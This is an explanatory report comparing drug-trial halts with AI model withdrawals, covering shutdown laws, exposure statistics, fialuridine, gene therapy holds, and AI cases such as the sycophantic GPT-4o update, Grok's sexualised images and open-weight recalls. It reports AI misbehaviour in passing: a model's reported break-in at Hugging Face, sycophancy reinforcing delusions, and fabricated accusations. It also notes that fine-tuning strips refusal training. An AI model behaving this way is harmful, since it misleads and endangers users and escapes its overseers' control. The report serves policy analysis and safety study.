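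Several proposals would put such a power into law. The AI Kill Switch Act, the July bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and require leading AI companies to build a way to carry one out. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, links the bill to the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. California published its own recommendations in November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three state and federal proposals that month, none enacted, and criticised them for not specifying what evidence would justify a shutdown. Frazier (2026) raised much the same problem in October in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*

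Rasser would give the job to a new agency with emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry or politicians. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, if the process is transparent and grounded in technical facts. A power with those conditions would resemble the FDA's, and would have required the government to say in June what it thought was wrong.

The European Union has the clearest statutory power to take a model offline. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. The request is in effect binding, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must give the provider the exact grounds and,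 unless the matter is urgent, at least ten working days to respond. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, seven weeks after the order against Anthropic, and the Commission does not appear to have used them to remove a model.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious, and have foreign services blocked. The UK has no comparable law for AI models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers. Governments can sometimes use older laws instead, or block a service nationally. Italy used data protection law to order restrictions on ChatGPT in 2023, and some countries have blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

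These powers differ in reach. A European recall would remove a model from the European market, but people elsewhere could keep using it. The American order was addressed to a company in the United States and ended access everywhere, including in British hospitals that a member of Parliament said had been using Fable 5. No other government could have ordered Anthropic to restore access.

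## How long harm takes to show

The June order against Anthropic took effect within five hours, but by then Amazon's researchers had found the bypass. In most halts, much of the delay comes before anyone knows there is a reason to stop. The harm has to develop, and people have to notice it, connect it with the product, and act.

The first three steps took less than a day with TGN1412, the antibody that injured six men in London. Other drugs, and probably some chatbots, do harm that takes months or years to appear, and many more people can be exposed in that time.

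### How many people a delay exposes

A simple formula gives the number of people exposed before a halt:

*people exposed* = *rate of new exposure* × *total delay*

Suppose a trial enrols 10 people a month and is halted 12 months after the first dose. By then 120 people have taken the drug. If the harm took nine months to develop, a sponsor that noticed it, understood it and stopped the trial the day it appeared would still have exposed 90 people. Only slower enrolment could have reduced that number.

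This assumes that the drug harms the first person who takes it. If it harms one person in 100, the trial will take an average of ten months and 100 participants to enrol someone the drug will injure. The 12-month delay starts only then, so the trial will have enrolled an average of about 220 people by the time the harm shows.

The formula needs more care for a hosted model, because the rate of new exposure is very high at first and then falls almost to zero. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and the rollback began three days after the full release. If each person used ChatGPT on only one day a week, and use was spread evenly, about 214 million people would have used the updated model in three days. Many people use ChatGPT more often, so the true number was probably higher. If the rollback had begun after one day, the same calculation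 gives 71 million. If OpenAI had first released the update to only 1% of its users, at most about 5 million people would have used it, however long the fault took to show.

Once nearly every regular user has used a new version, further delay in withdrawing it adds few people but gives the same people more exposure. That extra exposure matters a great deal if the harm builds up over months, but little if a single bad answer does all the damage.

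### What a trial without injuries can rule out

Even when nobody in a trial suffers a particular harm, the risk of it may be well above zero. Under the rule of three, if none of *n* people is harmed, we can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3/*n*. The Canadian statistician James Hanley helped make the rule known in a 1983 paper. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who may otherwise assume that a technique is safe because their first patients did well. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, applies the rule to proofreading. If 20 pages of a book have no typos, up to about 15% of its pages could still have one.

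The rule follows from a short calculation. If each person has a probability *p* of being harmed, the probability that all *n* people escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3.

| People followed, none harmed | Highest risk the result allows | The same risk among 500 million users |
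|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 50 million people |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 |

A trial with 300 participants can exclude risks above about 1%. A harm that affects one person in 10,000 has a 97% chance of not appearing in such a trial, but it would affect 50,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million users.

The upper limit is easy to misuse as an estimate. If no one is injured in a trial of 300 people, the upper limit is 1%, but the risk could well be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when used in a later decision. They would combine the trial's result with whatever else is known, such as experience with similar drugs.

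The rule also covers only harms that would have appeared during the study and that investigators would have recorded. If they follow 300 people for one month, they learn nothing about an injury that begins in the third month, and they can't count masses in the spine if they never scan it.

### Fialuridine: liver failure in the thirteenth week

Fialuridine was a promising drug for chronic hepatitis B. Starting in April 1992, the US National Institutes of Health gave it to 24 patients for 28 days. Virus levels fell by 70% to 95% at the higher doses, and side effects during treatment were mild and brief. By the rule of three, the absence of serious harm in 24 patients suggests a risk below about 12%, but only for harm that appears within the 28 days.

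In spring 1993 the same institution began a longer trial, in which 15 patients were to take either 0.10 or 0.25 mg of fialuridine per kilogram of body weight each day for 24 weeks (Mckenzie, Fried and colleagues, 1995, *Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine (fiau)*). Investigators examined them and tested their blood every week or two.

Fialuridine seemed to work very well for eight weeks. After the ninth week the side effects grew worse, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), and investigators reduced the dose for four patients and eventually stopped it for three. In the thirteenth week, one of those three, who had taken the last dose 17 days earlier, went to hospital with a failing liver. The investigators ended the trial the next day and told everyone to stop taking the drug. Seven patients still developed severe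 liver damage, which kept getting worse even after they stopped taking the drug. Five died, and the other two survived after liver transplants.

All seven had been on fialuridine for at least nine weeks. Four of the 15 patients had joined the trial two months after the others and had not yet been on the drug that long, so halting the trial may well have saved some of them.

The investigators acted quickly because they remembered a 59-year-old man from the 28-day trial. He had died in January 1993, four months after his last dose, with similar damage to his liver and pancreas. They had discussed his death at length with the sponsor, FDA and outside pathologists, but he had had his gallbladder removed after his last dose, and nobody could tell what had killed him. The Institute of Medicine later called his the first unequivocal death from fialuridine. It had taken more than five months to link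 his death to the drug, and 15 people started the longer course in that time.

A misleading blood test made the link harder to see. Damaged liver cells release certain enzymes, so a rise in these enzymes is normally a warning. In hepatitis B, the enzymes can also rise when treatment works, because the immune system is destroying infected cells. Investigators in the earlier trials took the rises as a sign that the drug was working. In spring 1993, enzymes also rose in two of 16 healthy volunteers, who had no infected cells, in a separate study by the drug company Eli Lilly. Some critics thought Lilly should have stopped every fialuridine trial at that point. The Institute of Medicine disagreed, because both volunteers felt well and patients had apparently tolerated much higher doses. The volunteers had taken only 10 mg in total when their enzymes rose, while patients had taken between 100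 mg and more than 1,000 mg.

An FDA task force proposed that investigators assume a drug caused any harm to trial patients, including harm that appears after treatment ends. The Institute of Medicine strongly opposed this, arguing that sponsors would abandon good drugs over deaths caused by the disease. It also found that comparing actual deaths with expected deaths would not have alerted investigators. If 2% to 4% of such patients die each year, a group of 24 has a 21% to 38% chance of at least one death in six months, even if the drug is harmless.

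Investigators who suspect a drug is harmful can test it more cautiously without abandoning it. In this trial, they could have taken two or three patients through the full 24 weeks before enrolling the rest. The Institute of Medicine recommended that sponsors consider, before a long trial, whether they know enough to enrol a large group at once.

### Spinal masses three to six years after one dose

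Regenxbio's RGX-121 is a gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease that damages the brain and other organs. Doctors give it once, into the fluid around the brain. In January 2026 Regenxbio (2026) announced that FDA had put it on hold because a child who had received a related therapy, RGX-111, four years earlier had developed a brain tumour. Doctors found the tumour on a routine scan of the five-year-old, who had no symptoms. DNA from the therapy had inserted itself into the tumour cells' DNA, and a gene that can promote cancer was overactive, but Regenxbio said nobody had established the cause.

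The company was surprised that FDA had included RGX-121, since none of its 32 patients had a reported tumour. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the tumour risk with 32 patients is about 9%, which is high for a brain tumour. The true limit was higher, because a tumour that takes four years to appear would not yet have shown up in patients treated more recently. FDA used evidence from a similar product, much as Winkler and colleagues recommend, which seems reasonable with so few patients.

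Regenxbio then added spine scans to its monitoring. On August 24 it disclosed a second hold on RGX-121, after the scans showed a small nodule or cyst in five patients, according to CGTLive's *FDA Places New Clinical Hold On RGX-121 for Hunter Syndrome* (2026). The five had received the therapy about three to six years earlier. None had symptoms, and radiologists thought the masses were probably benign.

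The masses may be unrelated to the treatment. Doctors do not normally scan the spines of people with Hunter syndrome, so researchers have no baseline for how common such masses are, according to Global Genes. Roberto Giugliani, a Brazilian specialist, suggested the masses could be part of the disease. Scanning a placebo group as well might have settled this. *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection* (Gardner, 2026) reports that FDA staff had earlier thought the company might need to run a placebo trial before approval, but dropped that view in June.

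Nobody knows when the masses formed, because nobody had looked. They might have been visible years earlier, in which case most of the delay was in noticing them. The therapy was also close to leaving trials. On August 6, 18 days before the second hold became public, Regenxbio (2026) told investors that FDA had confirmed it needed no further studies and that the company would reapply for approval within weeks. Approval would have exposed new patients at a faster rate, while any harm would have taken just as long to appear.

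### Harms from chatbots that build up slowly

Tay's racist posts and Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers were easy to recognise as faults because each post or picture was wrong on its own. Some other harms develop over many conversations in which every answer looks acceptable. Delusions are the most worrying example. If someone starts to believe that strangers are following them, a chatbot may take the idea seriously night after night until they act on it. A test that lasts only a few messages would miss this kind of failure. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

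Emotional dependence is harder to notice, because the person may value the relationship and see nothing wrong. In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week experiment with 981 people, randomly assigned to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, whichever version they had. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how people would have fared without one.

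People who lose a skill may not find out until they have to work without the tool. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. The AI was an image-recognition system, not a chatbot. In colonoscopies done without it, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients during the three months before its introduction and 22.4% during the three months after. The study was not randomised, and a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The clinics could detect the drop only because doctors still did some colonoscopies without the AI.

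Misuse can stay hidden for longer, because the person responsible wants it to. A company may discover a break-in months later and never learn that the attacker used an AI model to write the code. The model's provider may have the conversation in its logs but no reason to connect it with the break-in unless someone asks.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The best-known figures on distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The percentages are small, but TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then.

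| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI also warned that small differences in method could change the figures considerably, because a detector that searches for something rare will also flag many people who don't have it. If 700 of every million users are experiencing psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will find 630 true cases and about 1,000 false ones. Counting the flags without correcting for this would give a rate more than twice the true one.

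These figures are estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis, whatever its cause. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are unwell. Some of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal intent may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already desperate, and it may have helped some of them.

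OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare different models' answers in difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This is good evidence that GPT-4o often answered worse than it could have, at least in conversations chosen to be hard, but it does not show how many people GPT-4o harmed. Clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so even recognising a bad answer takes a fair amount of judgement.

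### What the lawsuits allege

In November 2025, some ChatGPT users and the families of others filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. The cases concern six adults and one teenager, four of whom died by suicide (Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

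GPT-4o had come out in May 2024, about 18 months earlier. The complaints are about the model as a whole, so rolling back one update in April 2025, a few days after its release, did not address the conduct they describe.

More suits followed in 2026. A man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week. The states coordinated their complaints and share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. The eight suits are therefore weaker evidence than eight separate investigations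 would be.

These are all allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged that behaviour like that of the April 2025 update can raise concerns about mental health. It has not conceded that the update, or GPT-4o in general, caused anyone's death.

A lawsuit can still uncover facts that no survey would, such as what the chatbot wrote and when, from full transcripts, and what the company knew, from internal documents. If a man with no history of delusions develops one over six weeks of conversations that reinforce it at every step, the chatbot is a plausible cause. The doctors who treated the fialuridine patients reasoned similarly from a single earlier death.

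### Why cause is so hard to establish

The safety board of Pfizer's torcetrapib trial could tell that the drug was killing people because half the patients did not take it and could be compared with those who did. Without that comparison, the board would have seen deaths among patients at high risk of heart disease and had little reason for alarm.

ChatGPT has no such comparison group. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about nine per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had the same rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have used it in their last days. Raising or lowering the rate by 5% would mean 3,600 more or fewer deaths a year. Nobody could tell from individual cases whether ChatGPT had raised the rate, lowered it or had no effect.

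Comparing users with non-users would not settle it either, because the two groups differ in age, country, wealth and loneliness, among other things. Comparing randomly assigned groups would be much better, and AI companies are unusually well placed to do this. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the weekly share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.08%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, a company would need about 1.2 million people in each group. No drug trial is nearly that large, but the two groups together would make up 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

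OpenAI already assigns users to different versions in its A/B tests. To detect harm that is slow to show, it would have to measure signs of distress as well as thumbs-up ratings, and keep the groups separate for months. Even then, it would learn only whether one version is worse than another, since both groups would still be using a chatbot. Time may be the harder problem, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o roughly every ten weeks and could easily replace a version before a three-month test of it had finished.

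## What stopping can and cannot undo

By the time anyone links a harm to a drug or an AI model, some people have already taken the drug or used the model. A halt protects everyone else, but it may do little for those people. A painkiller leaves the body within a day, while a gene therapy may stay for life. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every user in one evening, but Microsoft could not delete copies of a model that people had saved on their own computers.

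### How long a drug stays in the body

The body clears most drugs at a rate that depends on how much is left, so the amount falls by half in each fixed period, called the half-life. At time *t* after the last dose, the fraction left is:

(1/2)^(*t* ÷ half-life)

Half the drug remains after one half-life, a quarter after two and about 3% after five. Pharmacologists call this process washout and usually treat it as complete after five half-lives. The time this takes varies greatly.

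| | Short-acting pill | Long-acting antibody | Gene therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Ibuprofen | Nirsevimab, which protects babies against the virus RSV | RGX-121, for Hunter syndrome |
| Half-life | About 2 hours | About 71 days | None, because the gene is meant to last |
| Time until 3% is left | About 10 hours | About a year | Possibly never |
| What a halt does for someone already treated | Ends exposure the same day | Prevents another dose, while the last one fades over months | Prevents nothing already under way |

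If a trial of an antibody like nirsevimab stopped two months after babies were injected, more than half of the drug would still be in their bodies.

The 3% of a drug left after five half-lives, the conventional point for treating it as cleared, can still be active if the dose was very large. Five half-lives after one of the 50 mg doses in the Rennes trial, about 1.6 mg of BIA 10-2474 would have remained, and 0.25 mg was enough to block about half of the target enzyme. The drug would take between seven and eight half-lives to fall to 0.25 mg, or longer if earlier doses had built up.

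Doctors can sometimes speed up a drug's removal from the body. The active form of leflunomide, an arthritis drug, can take up to two years to disappear, but an 11-day course of cholestyramine, a powder that traps it in the gut, removes most of it. No similar treatment can remove a gene delivered by gene therapy. Once a virus has carried the new gene into a cell, the gene may remain there for the cell's lifetime. If the gene becomes part of the cell's own DNA, every daughter cell inherits a copy, so the number of copies in the body can grow after treatment ends.

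That permanence is also the reason to use gene therapy. The five RGX-121 patients with masses on their spines were stable or improving on tests of thinking and behaviour, according to *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026). Even if the therapy turns out to have caused the masses, removing the gene might do these patients more harm than good.

### Effects that last longer than the drug

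A drug's effects can continue long after it has left the body. Aspirin has a half-life of about 20 minutes, but it permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. Platelets cannot make more of the enzyme, so the effect lasts until the body has replaced the platelets, which takes seven to ten days.

Changes to the immune system can last long after a drug has left the body. Alemtuzumab, an antibody for multiple sclerosis, destroys certain white blood cells. It has mostly left the blood within about a month, but a year later the patient's T cells have generally not returned to their original level. About a third of patients develop a thyroid disorder, sometimes years after their last dose, because the immune system attacks the gland. Stopping the drug then does not cure the disorder, so doctors have to treat it separately.

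Patients who took fialuridine kept getting worse after they stopped. Researchers later found that the drug became part of the DNA in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, which helps explain this decline.

### Switching off a hosted model

Pulling back an AI model can leave up to five sources of exposure: any remaining access to the hosted model, copies of its weights, outputs that people have passed on, other models trained on those outputs, and changes in its users or in the computer systems it worked on.

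Access to a released AI model is the easiest thing to end. Anthropic took about four and a half hours to do it, and OpenAI took about 24 hours. A rollback can also restore the old model exactly, because the developer has a stored copy. Doctors have no equivalent way to restore a patient's liver after a drug has damaged it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with another OpenAI release, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. That model was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from one platform alone, and OpenAI would have had no way to take those copies back.

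A company may also cut off only one of several ways to use a model. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained in a letter that Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google, had produced a fabricated accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Within hours of the letter becoming public, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, as Whitwam (2025) reported in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), and anyone could still download the weights.

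Google said it took Gemma off its AI Studio website because people who were not developers had been using it there to ask factual questions (TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*). The removal probably reduced the number of people who mistook Gemma's answers for facts, but every downloaded copy could still produce the same falsehood. Blackburn (2025) told Google that the removal had not solved the problem and that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. The true number is probably much lower, since one developer can download a model many times.

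Even a complete withdrawal may only delay the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent tests. If a company withdraws a hosted model because of a dangerous capability, an open-weight model may have the same capability within a year, and nobody will be able to shut that model down.

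### Copies of open weights

When Meta closed Galactica's public demo after two days, it said the models would stay available to researchers. It had released them in five sizes, the largest with 120 billion parameters. Closing the demo therefore protected its casual visitors, but anyone with the right hardware could still use the models to generate invented references. Meta did not attempt a recall, so the case does not show that one would have failed.

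In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it. Those people put it back on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site for sharing code (Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment*). A third party's page on Hugging Face carries the original description, Microsoft AI's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024). Ollama, another distributor, has recorded about 357,000 downloads on its *wizardlm2* page.

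The licence also made a legal recall hard. The WizardLM team had released two of its three models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that gives recipients an irrevocable right to copy and share. Microsoft could ask platforms to remove copies of those two models, but people already had its permission to post them.

OctoAI, a company that ran models for paying customers, had put WizardLM-2 online under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" almost as soon as it came out. A customer who heard that Microsoft had withdrawn WizardLM-2 might not have realised they were using it. But OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that the surviving copies also let outsiders do the check Microsoft had missed. WizardLM-2 may have been no worse than other models of its time, and the missed test is not evidence that it was harmful.

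Repairs, like recalls, don't reach every copy of an open-weight model. If OpenAI fixes a hosted model, every user gets the fix. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it. Someone who wants the model for a harmful purpose has no reason to install the fix.

Use of an old open-weight model declines as people move to better ones, and large models are hard to run. The largest WizardLM-2 takes up 52 GB on Ollama even when heavily compressed, which is more memory than most home computers have. But this is a poor substitute for washout, because a criminal needs only one copy, and it works as well in ten years as on the day of release. According to Casper and colleagues, altered versions of open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making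 synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Irreversible actions are not always harmful. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. Most copies of Gemma probably do useful or harmless work, but a developer has to judge before release whether that will remain true.

Developers can postpone the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights. The Chinese company Z.AI first let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still have stopped everyone from using the model. Z.AI employees helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which uses this release as an example, but the reasoning holds for any developer.

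### Can developers make released weights safer or easier to trace?

If nobody can recall a model, the next best option is to release one that is hard to misuse. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. One person with the skill to do this can then share the altered model with thousands of people who couldn't do it themselves. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge instead, but Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best unlearning methods.

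Leaving knowledge out of a model from the start works better than removing it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. The strictest filter removed about 8% of documents. The filtered models knew much less about the topic but did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests.

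The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000. The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

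The result may not carry over to larger models or other subjects. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. They also question how well filtering can separate harmful skills from closely related useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer networks. Like choosing a lower first dose in a drug trial, filtering has to happen before exposure begins, so even where it works, it does nothing for models already released.

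Tracing is more practical after release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it as a priority because prevention alone cannot be relied on. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) use a simple fingerprint based on the large tables of numbers that make up a model's layers. They score each table by squaring every number, adding up the squares and taking the square root, then compare how the scores rise and fall from layer to layer in two models. In tests on more than 110 pairs, the method distinguished models trained independently, models of different sizes from the same series, and models built on the same base.

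It is less clear how well fingerprints survive deliberate disguise. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes weight-based fingerprints as typically weak after someone merges the model with another. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Vasilakos, 2026) reports a newer method that withstands merging, fine-tuning, compression and attempts to evade it.

Fingerprinting of this kind requires access to the suspect model's weights, so it can identify a copy on a public website, which the platform could then remove, but not one on a private computer. Even a perfect fingerprint shows only which model a copy came from, not who has used it, just as the batch number on a medicine bottle doesn't show who took the medicine.

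### Outputs that have already spread: the Grok images

Switching off a model does not delete what it has made. On December 29, 2025, a new feature let users of the social network X alter real photographs with xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Many asked it to undress women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. For *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images posted, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, which is about 200,000 for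 each day the halt was delayed.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated more than 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, based on a random sample of 20,000 images from a total of 4.6 million (The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026)). Its estimate is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

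X restricted the feature in stages. On January 8 it limited image creation to paying users, although The Star reported that others could still edit pictures. About a week later X said its Grok account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that this limit applies only where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely refused requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards, and that Grok's separate app and website had no such restriction. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that an analysis of material from mid-January found that most of it still showed nudity or sexual activity.

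Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok (Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026)). A national block can stop most people in a country from using a tool, but someone abroad can still use it to make an image of a woman who lives there.

None of these measures removed the existing images. X could have deleted the posts on its site almost at once, but AI Forensics (2026), a research group, found most of the content it studied still online after Grok's public acknowledgement of the abuse. In June, Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Images made there are private by default, so outsiders cannot count them.

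Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Some platforms also share hashes, short codes computed from an image, so they can recognise copies without sharing the image itself. These measures help remove public copies from cooperating sites but don't remove files from someone's phone, and in most cases the victim first has to find out that the image exists.

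The official response has been slow. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12 and was still gathering evidence on October 14 (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to block the site. But according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the law does not let it investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images. In July Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build in permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). An order could prevent new images of Asato but would not recall existing ones.

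### Models trained on outputs, and changes in people and systems

Some outputs become training data for other models, which can then pick up the first model's faults. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues trained a model to favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those sequences named owls as its favourite animal more often than before, although the sequences contained no reference to owls. The effect depended largely on both models starting from the same base model. Screening outputs for obviously bad content may therefore not be enough, but the experiment did not measure how often this happens outside the laboratory.

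Only the developer of the second model can correct it, usually by retraining from an earlier version without the suspect data. For a large model this can take weeks or months and cost a lot of money. A regulator can compel the developer to act, as in 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. But the regulator has to know that the second model exists. The fingerprint survey describes weight-based methods as weak here too, because a model trained on another's answers has its own weights.

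Changes to computer systems are often reversible if someone prepared for them. If an AI agent writes faulty code, engineers who notice the fault and kept the previous version can restore it in minutes. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database, nobody can restore it.

Changes in people are the least understood. A user can reconsider bad advice, and a doctor whose skills have slipped can practise, but withdrawing a model does not ensure that either will happen. The Polish colonoscopy study did not test whether doctors would recover if their clinics stopped using AI. OpenAI does not appear to have published any follow-up of people who used the flattering version of GPT-4o. Without such studies, estimates of how long these effects last are mostly guesses.

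### Finding the people affected

The FDA recommends following trial participants for up to 15 years after gene therapies designed to insert themselves into a cell's DNA, and for up to five years after those delivered by an adeno-associated virus, such as RGX-121. Five years may be too short, because doctors found some of the spinal masses about six years after treatment. Follow-up can also fail because people move or withdraw, or because the sponsor runs out of money, as TeGenero did within months of the London trial.

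An AI provider may have a better record of exposure than a drug trial does, because a chat log contains every word the model wrote, while a trial's file shows only that someone took 50 mg on Tuesday. But the trial's file also has blood tests and scans that help show how the drug affected the person. The chat log usually doesn't show what happened after the user left.

Providers could make more use of their logs. OpenAI could have searched its logs for users whom GPT-4o had encouraged to stop taking medicine, and sent them a correction. Instead, it explained the fault in public posts, which many of those users probably never saw. Such a search would mean examining private conversations and would flag some people by mistake, and a message could alarm someone who is already unwell. Still, sending a short correction to people who plainly received dangerous advice seems justified despite these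 drawbacks.

People who never used the model are harder to reach. In the Grok case, the company could have notified many of the women in the images, because the images were public and some of the women had accounts on X, but that case was unusual. If someone made similar images with an open-weight model on a private computer, the model's developer would not know that there was anyone to notify.

The ratings below are judgements, based on what each halt achieved or could have achieved.

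| Case | Stop the exposure? | Undo the effects? | Find the people harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGN1412 | Partly: later groups were spared, but six men had a full dose | Partly: all survived, some with permanent injuries | Yes: all were in one hospital |
| Fialuridine | Yes: dosing ended the next day | No: liver damage continued | Yes, though one earlier death went unexplained for months |
| RGX-121 | Only for people not yet treated | No: the gene stays | Yes: 32 known patients, some scanned years later |
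| GPT-4o update | Yes: in about a day | Partly: the old model returned, but some users had acted on its advice | Partly: logs show the advice but not the result |
| Galactica | Partly: the demo closed, but the weights stayed available | Partly: readers can correct false references they notice | No: nobody tracks the copies |
| WizardLM-2 | No: others reposted it | Unknown: no specific harm has come to light | No |
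| Gemma | Partly: it left one website | Partly: Blackburn could deny the claim publicly | Only those who complain |
| Grok images | Partly: restrictions came in stages and had gaps | Partly: X could delete posts but not saved copies | Partly: many victims were identifiable on X |

### Is AI easier to reverse than a drug?

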